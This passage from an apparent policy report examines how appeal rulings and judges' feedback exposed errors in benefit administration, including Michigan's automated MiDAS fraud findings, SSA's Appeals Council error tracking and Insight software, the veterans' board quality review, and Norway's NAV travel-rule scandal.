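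The Raad van State similarly concluded that it could and should have changed course earlier, and that it had failed to give parents the legal protection they were entitled to expect. It apologised, and described its 2011–12 reading as a trap of its own making because that reading later prevented it from considering proportionality. Its judges now aim to question agencies more critically, investigate facts themselves when a citizen is at a disadvantage, and avoid setting a general rule before they have seen enough different cases.

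### Telling ministers and parliament

The review also dealt with laws that judges cannot fix through interpretation. In October 2021 the Venice Commission, the Council of Europe's advisory body on constitutional law, recommended that Dutch judges have channels to tell the government and parliament about legislation that causes systemic problems. In this "signalling" role, judges describe the problem in a ruling, an annual report or direct contact with the legislature. Agencies do this too. For example, the UWV, which pays unemployment and disability benefits, writes to its minister about rules that work badly, and the minister passes the letter to parliament.

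The courts' annual report now lists problems that judges have found in legislation, and the government replies. In May 2025, parliament's justice committee asked for a response before the summer and an update on problems from earlier years. The Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid replied on 11 July with *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Justitie en Veiligheid* (2025). That year, the courts had also proposed solutions to several of the problems, which the ministry welcomed.

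The next reply, the Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Justitie en Veiligheid* (2026), came in June 2026. The courts had given a record number of opinions on proposed laws in 2025 and were worried that parliament and ministries were not making laws carefully enough. The state secretary reported raising this concern with other ministries.

Because of these exchanges, the government now has to answer for what it does about problems that judges report. Rotterdam's letter went unanswered, but members of parliament can now ask what became of a judge's report a year later. A minister can still welcome a signal and pass it on to colleagues without changing the law, and it is hard to find a benefit rule that the government changed in 2025 or 2026 because of a signal from the courts.

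Judges also limit what they report. The Dutch Supreme Court (Hoge Raad) explains in *Contacten met de wetgever*, part of its annual report for 2025, that it does not comment on political choices and raises only matters that come up in its cases. One example is a March 2025 ruling on what current law does not allow in compulsory admissions to care. Under the same limits, judges could have reported the harshness of the all-or-nothing rule, but not the risk model, because no parent had raised it on appeal.

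Some judges have been blunter. *Rechterlijke terugkoppeling*, a book about judges' feedback to the legislature, discusses an August 2024 ruling by the Amsterdam district court on the law that compensates the scandal's victims. The judge contrasted the law with the generous treatment politicians had promised and urged them not to let it come to another parliamentary inquiry with devastating conclusions. He told the newspaper NRC that he had considered other ways of raising his concerns.

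An earlier signalling system might not have rescued the parents, because in 2014 the lower house was pressing ministers to be stricter about benefit fraud. But if Rotterdam's judges had written to parliament that year as well as to the Council of State, their letter would have put the problem on the public record five years before the Council changed its position.

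## Michigan's automated fraud findings and the judges who reversed them

In the US state of Michigan, the administrative law judges who hear unemployment appeals rejected most of the automated fraud findings that came before them, whereas the Dutch Council of State upheld the Dutch agency's rule for eight years. Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency ran the $47 million Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), which issued the findings without human checks from 1 October 2013 to 7 August 2015, according to Government Technology.

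### From a discrepancy to a seized tax refund

MiDAS applied coded rules that the agency called logic trees. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan described how they worked in its *Opinion and Order Denying Motions by FAST Enterprises LLC*, a 2020 ruling in a suit by five claimants. The software compared the wages employers had reported with what people had said when they claimed benefits. If the two did not match, it sent the claimant a questionnaire. Claimants who dealt with the agency online had 10 days to reply, and those who used paper had 14. If no reply came, the software recorded that the claimant had intentionally misled the agency.

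People who replied were not much safer. The form asked whether they had intentionally given false information and why they had thought they were entitled to benefits. Answering "yes" to the first question led to a finding of fraud, as did answering "no" and then ticking any of three reasons, such as needing the money. Fraud, unlike a mistake, requires an intent to deceive, and MiDAS had no way to determine intent.

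The penalty was four times the overpayment, or twice if the overpayment was less than $500. The claimant had 30 days to appeal to a judge. After that, the software sent a demand for payment and, if the claimant didn't pay, arranged for the tax authorities to hand over the claimant's refunds. The agency could then take money from the claimant's wages.

Many people never saw the questionnaire. MiDAS reviewed six years of claims and posted questionnaires to online accounts that people had stopped using when their benefits ended, according to another ruling by the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan. The form also had no warning that not responding would count as fraud. The agency's consultants, CSG Government Solutions, had recommended that an examiner review the software's decisions.

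The agency did take CSG's advice on missing wage information. If neither the employer nor the claimant supplied usable details, it spread the person's reported earnings evenly over the weeks. This was the same mistake as Robodebt's income averaging, but the agency also added a fraud penalty.

### Khadija Cole's missed deadline

Khadija Cole received unemployment benefits from March to June 2014. On 12 February 2015, more than seven months after her benefits ended, MiDAS posted a questionnaire about unreported wages to her online account. She did not reply. Two weeks later the system found that she had committed fraud. An employee had opened the case, but the software moved it from "pending adjudication" to "issue closed" within seconds.

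The agency said in its notice that Cole had earned exactly $733.45 in each of the 13 weeks from 5 April to 28 June. The software had probably divided a total of about $9,535 by 13. The agency demanded back the $362 she had received for each week, a total of $4,706, plus a penalty of $18,824.

Cole testified that she received no email, questionnaire or finding, and that she first heard of the debt from a letter around the summer of 2016. Her time to appeal had run out more than a year before that. She filed for bankruptcy that October and admitted fraud in a settlement with the agency the following March. Her case shows how someone could lose the right to a hearing before knowing there was anything to appeal, although, given her admission, it is not a proven false finding.

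### What the judges did

Few figures are available on the judges' rulings. The Michigan Office of the Auditor General published a report on MiDAS in February 2016 and another on the agency's services to claimants that April, according to its *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) and Claimant Services* (2018). The first report found that judges had upheld the agency in only 8 per cent of fraud cases and 21 per cent of other cases, according to FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed* (2016). They had reversed, dismissed, modified or sent back the rest. Sending a case back does not clear the claimant, so the judges must have cleared somewhat fewer than 92 per cent of the people accused of fraud.

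Steve Gray, who ran the University of Michigan Law School's unemployment insurance clinic, told Michigan Public (2015) that almost every case he had seen reach a judge ended in dismissal.

The number of appeals is uncertain too. The Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) counts 4,955 fraud cases from the MiDAS period that ended through appeals and 62,784 in which nobody appealed. By those figures, about 7 per cent of people accused of fraud appealed. But in August 2015 the agency took back 8,500 appeals awaiting a judge, according to FOX 17's *Thousands of unemployment cases reviewed; 8% affirmed as fraud* (2015). If neither count includes those cases, and all of them concerned fraud, the share rises to about 18 per cent.

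No published figure seems to exist for how often the agency missed hearings under MiDAS. WKAR's *Michigan agency reverses unemployment fraud decision* (2013) reported that the agency had told staff in October 2012 to attend fraud hearings only when at least $15,000 was at stake, then withdrew the instruction the following April after lawmakers objected.

### What the agency did with the rulings

In October 2014, ten months before the automatic findings stopped, the commission that hears appeals from the judges held in *Proulx v. Horiba* that a fraud decision was inadequate because it gave a conclusion without supporting facts. The agency's standard notice had this fault. The ruling appears in conference papers published with Gerdes (2016), *"Robo-Fraud" Determinations and Related Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency Issues in Bankruptcy Cases*. Eighteen months after the ruling, Gray and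 two of his students still cited the same kind of unexplained accusation as an example of the agency's normal practice.

The commission did not always side with the judges, however. In February 2016 a judge named Goldstein ruled that a notice had denied a claimant due process because it did not identify his false statement. The commission reversed the ruling, holding that Goldstein had exceeded his authority.

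The agency's managers knew what the judges thought. They complained about critical judges to a senior official in the hearing system, who then pressured those judges, according to records obtained for the Detroit Free Press' *Judges feel pressured after blasting Michigan jobless agency* (2017). One judge said the agency had put him on a "hit list" and that he was then barred from fraud cases. Michigan's managers went further than Robodebt's operators, who ignored rulings they disliked but did not try to act against the judges who wrote them.

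Even case-by-case correction could fail. Jason Doss told Bridge Michigan that in March 2015 he found money missing from his pay because of an $84,000 debt. As far as he could tell, the debt concerned benefits he had already defended successfully before a judge.

The agency took back the 8,500 appeals and had its own staff review them. By September 2015 they had finished 7,328 and confirmed fraud in 582, or 8 per cent, the same proportion that the auditor reported for the judges. Terri Sims no longer faced a $27,000 demand, although the agency still wanted back the $6,800 she had received in benefits. For people like her, the staff reviews were much quicker than waiting for a hearing, but they also meant that no judge ruled on thousands of cases the agency would probably have lost.

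In its published reply to the February 2016 audit, the agency said it had made changes in 2015 to help MiDAS and the judges' case-management software handle appeals efficiently. These changes could speed up appeals, but no one would learn from them why the agency kept losing. The agency could have recorded a coded reason for each reversal, as the federal Social Security Administration does for disability appeals.

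### Which cases the 93 per cent covers

The best-known figure about MiDAS comes from a review rather than appeals. In late 2016 the agency and the US Department of Labor re-examined 22,427 of the 53,633 cases the system had flagged as fraud. They found no fraud in 20,965, or 93 per cent, according to Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at 'false' unemployment claims* (2017). The Associated Press (2017) reported that the computer had handled these cases alone.

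A larger review, completed in August 2017, covered all the fraud findings that nobody had appealed.

| How the agency made the finding | Cases reviewed | Findings reversed |
|---|---|---|
| By computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| By computer, then referred to an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

The 93 per cent figure is therefore too high for the automatic findings as a whole. If the 40,195 cases include the first batch, the reviewers must have reversed about three-quarters of the rest.

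The second row suggests that a human check might not have solved the problem. Investigators did better than the computer, or had different cases, but they still wrongly accused thousands of people. Staff who made fraud findings used the same logic trees, so they too had to treat an unanswered questionnaire as proof of intent.

Claimants could still owe money after a reversal. In most of the reversed cases, the person had received money they were not entitled to but had not meant to cheat. An interim report on the cases with staff involvement, the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), found that 72 per cent of the reversals involved quarterly wages that the agency had averaged, and only 0.5 per cent involved a case that a judge had sent back. By August 2017 the agency was refunding $20.8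 million.

### What ended the automatic findings

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 May 2015 | Gray and a colleague, Luke Shaefer, write to the US Department of Labor about the fraud findings |
| July 2015 | Local news outlets report on false accusations and a backlog of 23,000 hearings |
| 7 August 2015 | The agency stops making automatic fraud findings |
| 4 September 2015 | A Labor Department official warns the agency that an automated system may not decide fraud |
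| November 2015 | The Labor Department formally finds that the practice broke federal rules |
| February and April 2016 | The state auditor publishes the two reports |
| February 2017 | The agency settles a federal lawsuit, *Zynda v. Arwood* |

Sharon Moffet-Massey, the agency's director from April 2014, testified that she ordered the change because staff had told her the system was finding fraud too often. Her testimony appears in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Opinion and Order on Motions for Summary Judgment*, in a case where she was a defendant and so had reason to present herself as responsive. But the timing rules out most other explanations. At that point, the auditor had not yet reported and no court had ordered the agency to stop. The *Zynda* settlement formalized what the agency had been doing since August 2015, according to the Michigan Unemployment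 Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer-determined fraud cases* (2017). The state law banning fraud findings based only on computer-identified discrepancies also came later.

Federal pressure is harder to rule out. The Labor Department began its review around 2015, possibly before the change, and had the clinic's letter by May. But its formal warning came four weeks after the change, and Moffet-Massey responded by defending the legality of automatic findings she had already stopped.

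Press coverage peaked in the weeks before 7 August and probably contributed. Michigan Public had just reported that a man named Patterson spent the $2,000 he had set aside for taxes on a lawyer and won because there was no evidence of fraud. Stories like his depended on appeals, because a judge's ruling let reporters say the accusation was false.

The number of appeals may also have mattered. The backlog peaked at more than 26,000 cases of all kinds in April 2015, and the agency took back the 8,500 appeals in the same month that it stopped the automatic findings. Managers may have worried more about the judges' backlog than about anything the judges wrote.

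### Whether the warning came too late

The agency may have been slow because too few people appealed in time for anyone to notice a pattern. At least four in five of those accused did not appeal, and many learned of the accusation only when they lost a tax refund. In their letter to the Labor Department, Shaefer and Gray made this point about people who had moved.

The appeal rulings alone could have led the agency to suspect the fault. If an official had looked at the first 100 fraud rulings and found that judges had upheld eight, the true rate among similar appeals would almost certainly have been below 20 per cent. People who appeal are not typical of everyone accused, but a rate that low was reason enough to check a random sample of the other findings. When the agency finally checked cases that nobody had appealed, it upheld almost the same share as the judges had.

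The hundredth ruling cannot be dated without monthly figures. But the Free Press describes the judges as among the first to raise the alarm, and the *Proulx* decision shows that a fraud case had already passed through two levels of appeal by October 2014.

It is more accurate to say that the warning arrived and nobody was responsible for acting on it, but that understates the agency's fault. Moffet-Massey had authority over changes to MiDAS and received updates on it at least every two weeks, yet she testified that she knew of no problems beyond "a hiccup here or there". Stephen Geskey, who ran the policy unit, said he had advised against the fraud rules and that his advice "went unheeded", although it is unclear whether he gave it to her or to her predecessor. Another manager, Clayton Tierney, testified that he and Geskey had looked into whether the agency was treating every overpayment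 as fraud and had concluded that it was not.

Some people did have authority, and at some point two of them asked the right question. There is no sign that anyone had the job of comparing the judges' rulings and reporting the result to the director. The managers who did keep track of the rulings treated them as a problem with the judges.

The agency also had a financial reason not to examine the system closely. Its penalty and interest fund grew from $3.1 million to $102.5 million in four years, according to SBAM's *UIA to refund $20.8M after nearly 70% fraud cases overturned*. That does not prove that anyone kept the system running for the money, but fixing it would have reduced the agency's penalty income.

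### The replacement for MiDAS

The agency kept using MiDAS after August 2015, but staff decided whether a claimant had committed fraud. Gray later became the agency's director, and during the pandemic the agency removed some of the system's fraud controls to pay claims faster. Bridge Michigan reported that auditors also criticised this change.

The agency chose a contractor in November 2022 to build a replacement for MiDAS and was still designing the new system in December 2023 (Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency, 2023). The agency's *Michiganders benefit from UIA reforms inspired by pandemic-era lawsuit* (2025) announced six more advocates to help people with appeals and described a working group of labour, business and claimant representatives. It is unclear how far the new system had replaced MiDAS by 2026, or whether it records why judges overturn decisions.

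The agency now has a check that does not depend on appeals. Its fraud division regularly looks for sudden increases in new investigations, according to an agency letter quoted in *Michigan UIA notification of Integrity Data Hub error*, a 2024 records request by the journalist Todd Feathers. The letter said that one such check had exposed a programming error that was opening too many cases. Fraud accusations rose by 500 per cent shortly after MiDAS started, according to an article Gray co-wrote, in the papers published with Gerdes. The same check would therefore have given the agency a reason to investigate before the first appeal reached a judge.

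## American disability and veterans' appeals where feedback was built and measured

Human judges decide American disability appeals at the Social Security Administration (SSA) and veterans' appeals at the Board of Veterans' Appeals. Their work is relevant to automated systems because both agencies built a regular way to tell decision-makers where they had gone wrong, which Michigan's unemployment agency lacked. At the Board, researchers also measured whether this feedback made any difference.

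When SSA denies someone disability benefits, that person can ask for reconsideration, then for a hearing before an administrative law judge, then for review by the agency's Appeals Council, and can finally sue in federal court. The Council and the courts can both remand a case, which means sending it back for a new decision. In 2013 the average SSA judge decided nearly 540 cases, more than two per working day, according to *Rethinking Judicial Review of High Volume Agency Adjudication*.

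### Recording why cases came back

Gerald Ray, a judge on the Appeals Council, helped run its data project and later described it with the law professor Jeffrey Lubbers in *A Government Success Story* (2015). They write that Council members had long known which mistakes kept recurring but had no data to prove it. The most common reasons for remand had barely changed over the years, so the judges were evidently not learning much from having cases sent back.

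In March 2008 the Council gave its reviewers software that replaced free-text analysis, written on a variety of forms, with set questions about how the judge had applied each policy. The questions followed a decision tree with about 2,000 possible outcomes, which Council members had drawn from the agency's rules. A year later, staff also began recording the reasons courts gave for their remands. By 2012 the Council was tracking 170 types of error.

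This was much more informative than the British drop-down list. The Council could require this detail because its own staff, not independent judges, filled in the answers.

The data let the Council distinguish one judge's errors from widespread ones. If a single judge kept making a mistake, the Council could send training on that point, but if nearly all the judges made it, the policy itself was probably unclear. Council staff found such policies using heat maps, which are tables shaded to show where each error was most common. *Artificial Intelligence for Adjudication* (Glaze, Ho and colleagues, 2022) reports that the staff made hundreds of changes to the agency's procedural manual. The staff also showed federal judges how reasons for remand varied between courts, which most of the judges had never seen.

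Data like these would be just as useful for an automated system, because they show when the rule itself needs changing. But the Council's changes mostly improved future decisions. When it examined 60 or more of one judge's cases in a "focused review", it did not change the outcomes, even if they were wrong, except for possible fraud and in a few other circumstances.

From the 2011 financial year, the Council also checked a random sample of about 3,500 to 7,100 decisions a year that nobody had appealed, most of them awards. Ray and Lubbers wrote that the Council hoped to sample unappealed refusals too. Until it did, its checks missed wrongful refusals, as the British department's checks did.

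### Showing judges their own results

In 2012, SSA's inspector general found that most judges did not receive the results when the agency reviewed their decisions. A tool called "How MI Doing?" (MI stands for management information) showed judges their own performance figures and let them compare these with their peers'. In August 2014, the Council launched training modules on common reasons for remand and began attaching them to the tool. A judge whose decisions were repeatedly remanded for the same reason could open a short desk guide or a longer explanation with links to the policy.

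The comparison covered workload as well as errors, so it could also encourage judges to hurry, much as Comcare's targets could encourage staff to defend poor decisions. Ray's claim for feedback was fairly modest. The Business of Government's *Gerald Ray, Social Security Administration* reports him as saying that people who receive feedback tend to follow the process "even if outcomes still diverge".

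Ray and Lubbers call the results impressive. Their figures, for financial years, are mixed.

| | 2010 | 2011 | 2012 | 2013 | 2014 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appeals to the Council, as a share of hearing decisions open to appeal | 39.5% | 45.2% | 38.9% | 37.6% | 37.4% |
| Council remands, as a share of all its decisions | 21.8% | 21.2% | 18.6% | 17.1% | 14.3% |
| Lawsuits, as a share of Council decisions open to challenge | 16.2% | 15.1% | 13.0% | 13.7% | 14.0% |
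| Court remands, as a share of new lawsuits | 49.5% | 43.7% | 40.4% | 37.2% | 47.4% |

The Council's remand rate fell by about a third, but the Council itself decides which cases to send back. Its output rose from 100 to 146 cases per employee between 2011 and 2013, and reviewers working faster may have found fewer errors. The courts provide an outside check, and by 2014 their remand rate had nearly returned to its starting level. This rate is rough because it divides a year's remands by the same year's new lawsuits, many of which the courts will not yet have decided.

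The inspector general's figures are more encouraging. A report on judges who both decided and allowed unusually many claims identified quality problems in 28 per cent of cases in 2013, down from 66 per cent in 2010. But SSA had also begun to monitor such judges closely and limit how many cases some of them received. In the same years it redesigned its training, and judges refused a growing share of claims. Without a comparison group, nobody can tell how much the feedback contributed. The training modules cannot explain the fall in Council remands, because they were introduced less than two months before the last of these years ended.

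*Reviewing Administrative Review* also raises doubts about the quality of the Council's reviews. It examines nearly four million decisions by SSA judges and the Council from 2010 to 2014. SSA assigns cases to judges at random, so a judge who refuses many more claims than colleagues in the same office is probably refusing some that the others would allow. The Council should therefore have overturned such judges more often, but on average it did not. The article's explanation is that the Council could not reconsider the facts as a whole, yet had to reverse decisions over harmless mistakes. A judge who learns from remands like these may write more complete opinions but still refuse the same people.

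### Insight

The Council's staff later developed Insight, a program that reads the text of a decision and flags possible errors. It runs about 30 checks, some based on fixed rules and others on machine learning. For example, if a judge cites a rule for claimants over a certain age, Insight can check that rule against the claimant's date of birth. It does not decide the claim or recommend a remedy. SSA offered Insight to all Council staff in August 2017 and finished introducing it in the hearing offices in September 2018. Hearing office staff can use it to check drafts before a judge issues them.

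Most of what is known about Insight's effects comes from SSA's own studies, which SSA OIG's *The Social Security Administration's Use of Insight Software to Identify Potential Anomalies* (2019) summarises. The larger study covered about 50,000 cases at the Council. Analysts who used Insight recorded 0.9 errors per case, compared with 0.7 for those who did not. Superiors returned 12.6 per cent of the Insight users' cases for more work, compared with 21.5 per cent for non-users. Insight users also finished their cases an average of 4.7 days sooner.

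These differences are sizeable, but analysts chose whether to use the program, and the more careful ones may have been more likely to try it. Some of the additional errors may not have been real. Of the 274 users who responded to a survey, 71 said the flags were inaccurate or needed improvement, although about three-quarters found the program useful.

SSA hoped Insight would reduce remands by catching errors in draft decisions, but SSA OIG could not tell whether it had, because the agency had not tracked remands. A large reduction was unlikely anyway, because SSA required staff to use Insight only for decisions entirely in the claimant's favour. Claimants who win in full seldom appeal, and SSA reviewed only 1.6 per cent of favourable decisions on its own initiative in 2014 and 2015. The agency planned to extend the requirement to refusals, where Insight could help claimants more.

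The inspector general also found that SSA's policy office had never checked the flags. Insight compares a decision with the agency's policy. If that policy misstates the law, as the British guidance on carers' earnings did for ten years, it could flag a lawful decision as an error. An agency that relied on such a tool would then apply the mistaken policy more consistently.

In 2022 Glaze, Ray and colleagues wrote that formal evaluation of Insight's effect on accuracy and remands was still limited. According to the federal data catalogue's entry for *INSIGHT*, updated in March 2025, the program analyses both hearing decisions and Appeals Council decisions, but the data are not public. It is hard to find evidence from 2025 or 2026 that this or a similar AI tool has reduced the number of decisions agencies lose on appeal.

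### The experiment at the Board of Veterans' Appeals

Veterans can appeal a benefits decision to the Board, and then to the U.S. Court of Appeals for Veterans Claims. In 1998 the Board set up a quality review programme, in which a team of full-time staff lawyers read a random 5 to 10 per cent of the draft opinions written by the Board's judges. If the lawyers found a legal error, they wrote to the judge, who could correct the draft before the Board issued it. The programme's official purposes were to measure accuracy and reduce the number of cases the court sent back.

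Because drafts were selected for review at random, reviewed and unreviewed drafts were alike on average. If review worked, veterans should have appealed fewer of the reviewed decisions, or the court should have sent fewer of them back. Ho, Handan-Nader and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Quality review of mass adjudication*, using internal records of nearly 600,000 cases. One co-author, David Ames, had run the Board's quality review office. They found no appreciable effect on appeals or reversals, and their estimates were precise enough that chance is an unlikely explanation.

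The researchers blame the standard the reviewers applied. For more than a decade, the Board told Congress and the public that 91 to 95 per cent of its decisions were accurate. Yet when veterans appealed decisions in which the reviewers had found no error, the court sent back nearly three-quarters of them, according to SIEPR's *New research finds flaws in veterans' claims system*, an article from the Stanford institute where Ho works.

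A hypothetical example shows how little the review could achieve. Suppose the lawyers read 1,000 drafts and find errors in 6 per cent, so 60 judges receive a memo and 940 drafts go out unchanged. If veterans appeal against one decision in ten, the court reviews 94 of the 940 and sends back about 70. Even if every judge who receives a memo corrects the draft, the memos could prevent at most six remands.

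The reviewers were supposed to apply the court's standard. *Veterans' Benefits*, from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, records that by 2004 the Board was counting only errors it expected to lead to a reversal or remand, as GAO had recommended. The reviewers were therefore either very poor at predicting what the court would do or not really trying to. Ho and colleagues favour the second explanation and call the programme's failure "likely by design", because a stricter review would have lowered the accuracy figure. In *Due Process and Mass Adjudication*, Ames, Handan-Nader and colleagues argue that the Board used the programme to placate Congress. Ames was well placed to know, although he had also piloted an alternative that the article recommends.

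The reported accuracy did not seem to depend much on the judges' workload. The Board decided 52,661 cases in 2017 and 85,288 in 2018, and it reported 94 per cent accuracy for 2018, according to SIEPR's *When the VA misrepresents performance, veterans suffer*.

The experiment is good evidence that an agency can run a feedback programme for years, with capable staff, and get nothing from it. It is much weaker evidence that feedback cannot work, since most of the judges whose drafts were reviewed received no criticism. The feedback also came from colleagues before the decision was issued, so the experiment did not test whether judges learn from cases they lose in court. If a memo improved all of a judge's later decisions, a comparison of reviewed and unreviewed cases would have missed the effect, because both groups would have improved.

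Software would apply a correction that a judge might ignore, but someone would still have to choose the right standard to test the software against. Robodebt's operators could have reported almost perfect accuracy if they had tested their program against the averaging formula, even though the formula itself was flawed.

The Board has kept much of this approach. GAO's *VA Disability Benefits* (2023) describes reviewers who look only for "undebatable" errors, and who need their chief and most of their team to agree before they can send a judge a memo. The judge may ignore it, and the Board does not check whether anyone corrects the error. GAO could not verify the published accuracy rate for two of the four years it examined because the Board had lost the data. Over three years, the court sent back about 80 per cent of the Board decisions that veterans appealed, often because the Board's judge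 had not explained the findings properly.

The Board has better information about its losses than the Australian agencies had about their settlements. When a veteran's representative and the department's lawyers agree that a case must go back to the Board, they file a joint motion that identifies the Board's errors. Staff also sort the reasons for the court's remands into categories, but the Board had not fully analysed what caused the most common reasons. GAO made four recommendations, including that the Board do this analysis, and GAO's *Board of Veterans Appeals* page lists all four as open. CCK Law's *Seven Years of the Appeals Modernization Act*, an article by a former Board judge for a firm that represents veterans, reports that the court was still returning about 80 per cent of the decisions it reviewed, based on data up to the 2025 financial year.

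### Non-acquiescence as an open policy

Feedback is of little use if the agency rejects what the court said. In the 1980s SSA openly practiced non-acquiescence, obeying rulings only for the people who had won them.

Each federal court of appeals covers a region called a circuit, and its precedents bind the lower courts there. SSA argued that the Social Security Act required a uniform national disability programme, so it would not change its policies to suit one circuit. For example, the Ninth Circuit, which covers the western states, held in the early 1980s that SSA could not stop disability benefits without evidence that the recipient's condition had improved. SSA refused to apply the ruling to other claimants. People who had lost benefits challenged the refusal in a class action, *Lopez v. Heckler*, and in 1984 Congress wrote a similar requirement into law.

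Ray and Lubbers report that courts allowed several other large class actions and that SSA had to decide many claims again. A policy meant to limit each ruling to one person led to corrections for whole groups.

SSA later adopted a regulation on circuit rulings that conflict with its policy. The agency follows such a ruling within that circuit unless it plans to seek further review or argue the point again in another case. It publishes an "acquiescence ruling" to explain to staff how to apply the decision.

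This can take a long time. In *Bloodsworth v. Heckler* (1983), the Eleventh Circuit, which covers Alabama, Florida and Georgia, allowed claimants to sue when the Appeals Council dismissed their request for review. The Social Security Administration issued the matching acquiescence ruling 16 years later, in 1999. In most of the country, claimants still could not sue over a dismissal until 2019, when the Supreme Court held in *Smith v. Berryhill* that those who had already had a hearing could sue if the Council dismissed their request as late.

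Uniformity is a serious argument for non-acquiescence. Two people with the same illness should not receive different benefits just because they live on different sides of a state border. It also makes sense to let courts disagree. If an agency changed its policy everywhere after its first defeat, other courts might never consider the question, and the first court may have been wrong, as the Australian tribunal was twice in Chaplin's case.

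The main objection to non-acquiescence is that only people who sue get the benefit of the law. In 2014 about 37 per cent of the claimants who could appeal to the Council did so, and about 14 per cent of those who could then go to court did. At those rates, only about 5 in every 100 people who lose all or part of their claim at a hearing reach a court. The other 95, many of them ill and some without a lawyer, would have to accept a reading of the law that the court had already rejected.

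Both arguments for the policy are much weaker inside the circuit that made the ruling. Judges there have to follow the precedent, so another lawsuit is unlikely to produce a different view. The policy also makes results less uniform there, because two neighbours with identical claims get different results if only one of them sues. Within the circuit, an agency has a good reason to keep refusing to follow the ruling only while it is actively trying to get it overturned.

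Even so, an announced refusal is easier to fight than a hidden one like Robodebt's. SSA's opponents could bring a case for everyone affected while the policy was in force, and Congress could change the law.

An announcement also helps the people who maintain software. An acquiescence ruling sets out which rule applies in which states, and a programmer can code that as a condition based on the claimant's address. Insight already links to the relevant acquiescence rulings when it prepares a case for staff. If an agency quietly ignores a court ruling, its code and documentation may not mention it, and a programmer who inherits the system years later could easily assume that the calculation is lawful.

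## Appeals as information for voters and legislators

Congress could act against the Social Security Administration's non-acquiescence in 1984 because the policy was public. Legislators usually know much less about what an agency is doing. They cannot inspect millions of benefit decisions, so they depend on others to tell them when something is wrong.

### The argument for appeals as a democratic safeguard

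*Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (McCubbins and Schwartz, 1984) distinguishes two ways for legislators to supervise an agency. In "police patrol" oversight, they examine some of the agency's work on their own initiative. In "fire alarm" oversight, they create procedures that let citizens and interest groups complain, and they respond to those complaints. The paper argues that Congress relied on fire alarms because they were efficient, and that this was not neglect. A right of appeal can serve as a fire alarm.

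People who receive benefits need such an alarm more than a shop's customers do. In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman argued that people unhappy with an organisation can leave it (exit) or complain (voice). A shopkeeper who gives bad service loses customers and notices the drop in takings even if nobody complains. But someone whose sickness benefit has stopped has no rival agency to go to. If she gives up claiming, the agency saves money, so her leaving doesn't warn it of a problem. Her only way to alert the agency is to complain, and an appeal is a complaint that it has to answer.

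A clerk who keeps seeing the same unfair result may tell a manager, a union or a member of parliament. If software replaces the clerk, those reports stop, and legislators and voters depend more on appeals to learn of the problem. If the agency then settles the appeals, withholds the rulings or ignores them, elected officials don't learn of the problem and voters cannot judge a government on it.

An alarm that reaches a legislature may still achieve nothing. Hall and Miler (2008) point out that, even with formal procedures, oversight depends on individual legislators choosing to intervene. An industry with lobbyists can press them to do so, but most benefit claimants cannot. The press and campaign groups may help, although Seifter (2018) finds that American state agencies are generally less transparent than federal ones and that fewer watchdog groups and reporters follow them. Michigan's unemployment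 agency had been making automatic fraud findings for almost two years before local reporters took up the story.

Scholars have long disagreed about how well oversight works. Some think legislators who delegate to expert officials have in effect given up control, while others think oversight is enough to prevent this (Lupia and McCubbins, 1994, *Learning from Oversight*). How well it works probably depends on who is harmed and whether they know it.

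### Norway's ban on unapproved trips abroad

Norway's welfare agency, NAV, wrongly penalised people for travelling within Europe. Officials, rather than an automated system, applied the rule, so the case can help separate the effects of automation from the effects of ignoring appeals.

Norwegian law required people on three sickness-related benefits to stay in Norway unless NAV gave them permission to travel, which it generally limited to four weeks a year. But Norway belongs to the European Economic Area (EEA), whose rules let people keep such benefits while staying in another member country, and those rules took precedence over the Norwegian requirement. NAV nevertheless stopped or reclaimed the benefits of people who had gone shopping in Sweden or visited family in Germany without permission. If they had not told NAV about the trip and the sum was large enough, NAV generally reported them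 for fraud.

The Oslo law professors Eriksen and Ikdahl, in *On the Edge*, trace the error to 1994, when the EEA Agreement took effect. They report that at least 7,510 people received wrongful decisions and that the error affected at least 64 criminal convictions. Many of the criminal cases were reopened and ended in full or partial acquittals.

Earlier counts were lower. NewsInEnglish.no's *Welfare recipients wrongly convicted* (2019) reported nearly 40 on the day the scandal broke, and Verfassungsblog's *The Impossibility of Upholding the Rule of Law* (2019) at least 48 two weeks later, 36 of whom had received prison sentences. The University of Oslo refers to at least 80 people falsely accused, a number that may include some who were never convicted.

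| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| June 2010 | NAV's directorate asks the ministry whether a tribunal ruling on unemployment benefit also affects other benefits |
| June 2017 | The tribunal first rules that NAV has misapplied the EEA rules on sickness benefits |
| November 2017 | NAV's internal appeals unit writes to the directorate about the rulings |
| November 2018 | The tribunal says it may refer the question to the EFTA Court, which interprets EEA law for Norway |
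| Around the end of 2018 | The directorate contacts the ministry about changing the practice |
| Spring 2019 | NAV tells its staff about the change |
| 28 October 2019 | The minister, Anniken Hauglie, discloses the error at a press conference |

The tribunal, called the National Insurance Court, is formally an administrative body but can remake a decision on every point (merits review), according to Norges offentlige utredninger's *NOU 2023* (2023). It did little to draw attention to the problem before 2017. Nordic Labour Journal's *How Norway got EU benefit regulations wrong for seven years* reports that after the current EEA rules arrived in 2012, the tribunal backed NAV for five years without questioning NAV's interpretation of them.

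The tribunal's later rulings had no immediate effect either. According to the Supreme Court of Norway's *HR-2021-1453-S* (2021), the tribunal set aside several of NAV's decisions between June 2017 and the summer of 2018, but NAV neither changed its practice nor appealed. Robodebt's operators had responded similarly to their defeats.

The Supreme Court case concerned a man identified as A, who made 14 trips to Italy between 2010 and 2012 while receiving an allowance for people whose health limits their work. He asked NAV about two of the trips, and it approved both. He did not ask about the other 12, and the courts convicted him of fraud. A lower court reduced his 75-day sentence to community service, but the Supreme Court restored the original sentence in March 2017. He was in prison from January to March 2018, more than six months after the tribunal first ruled against NAV.

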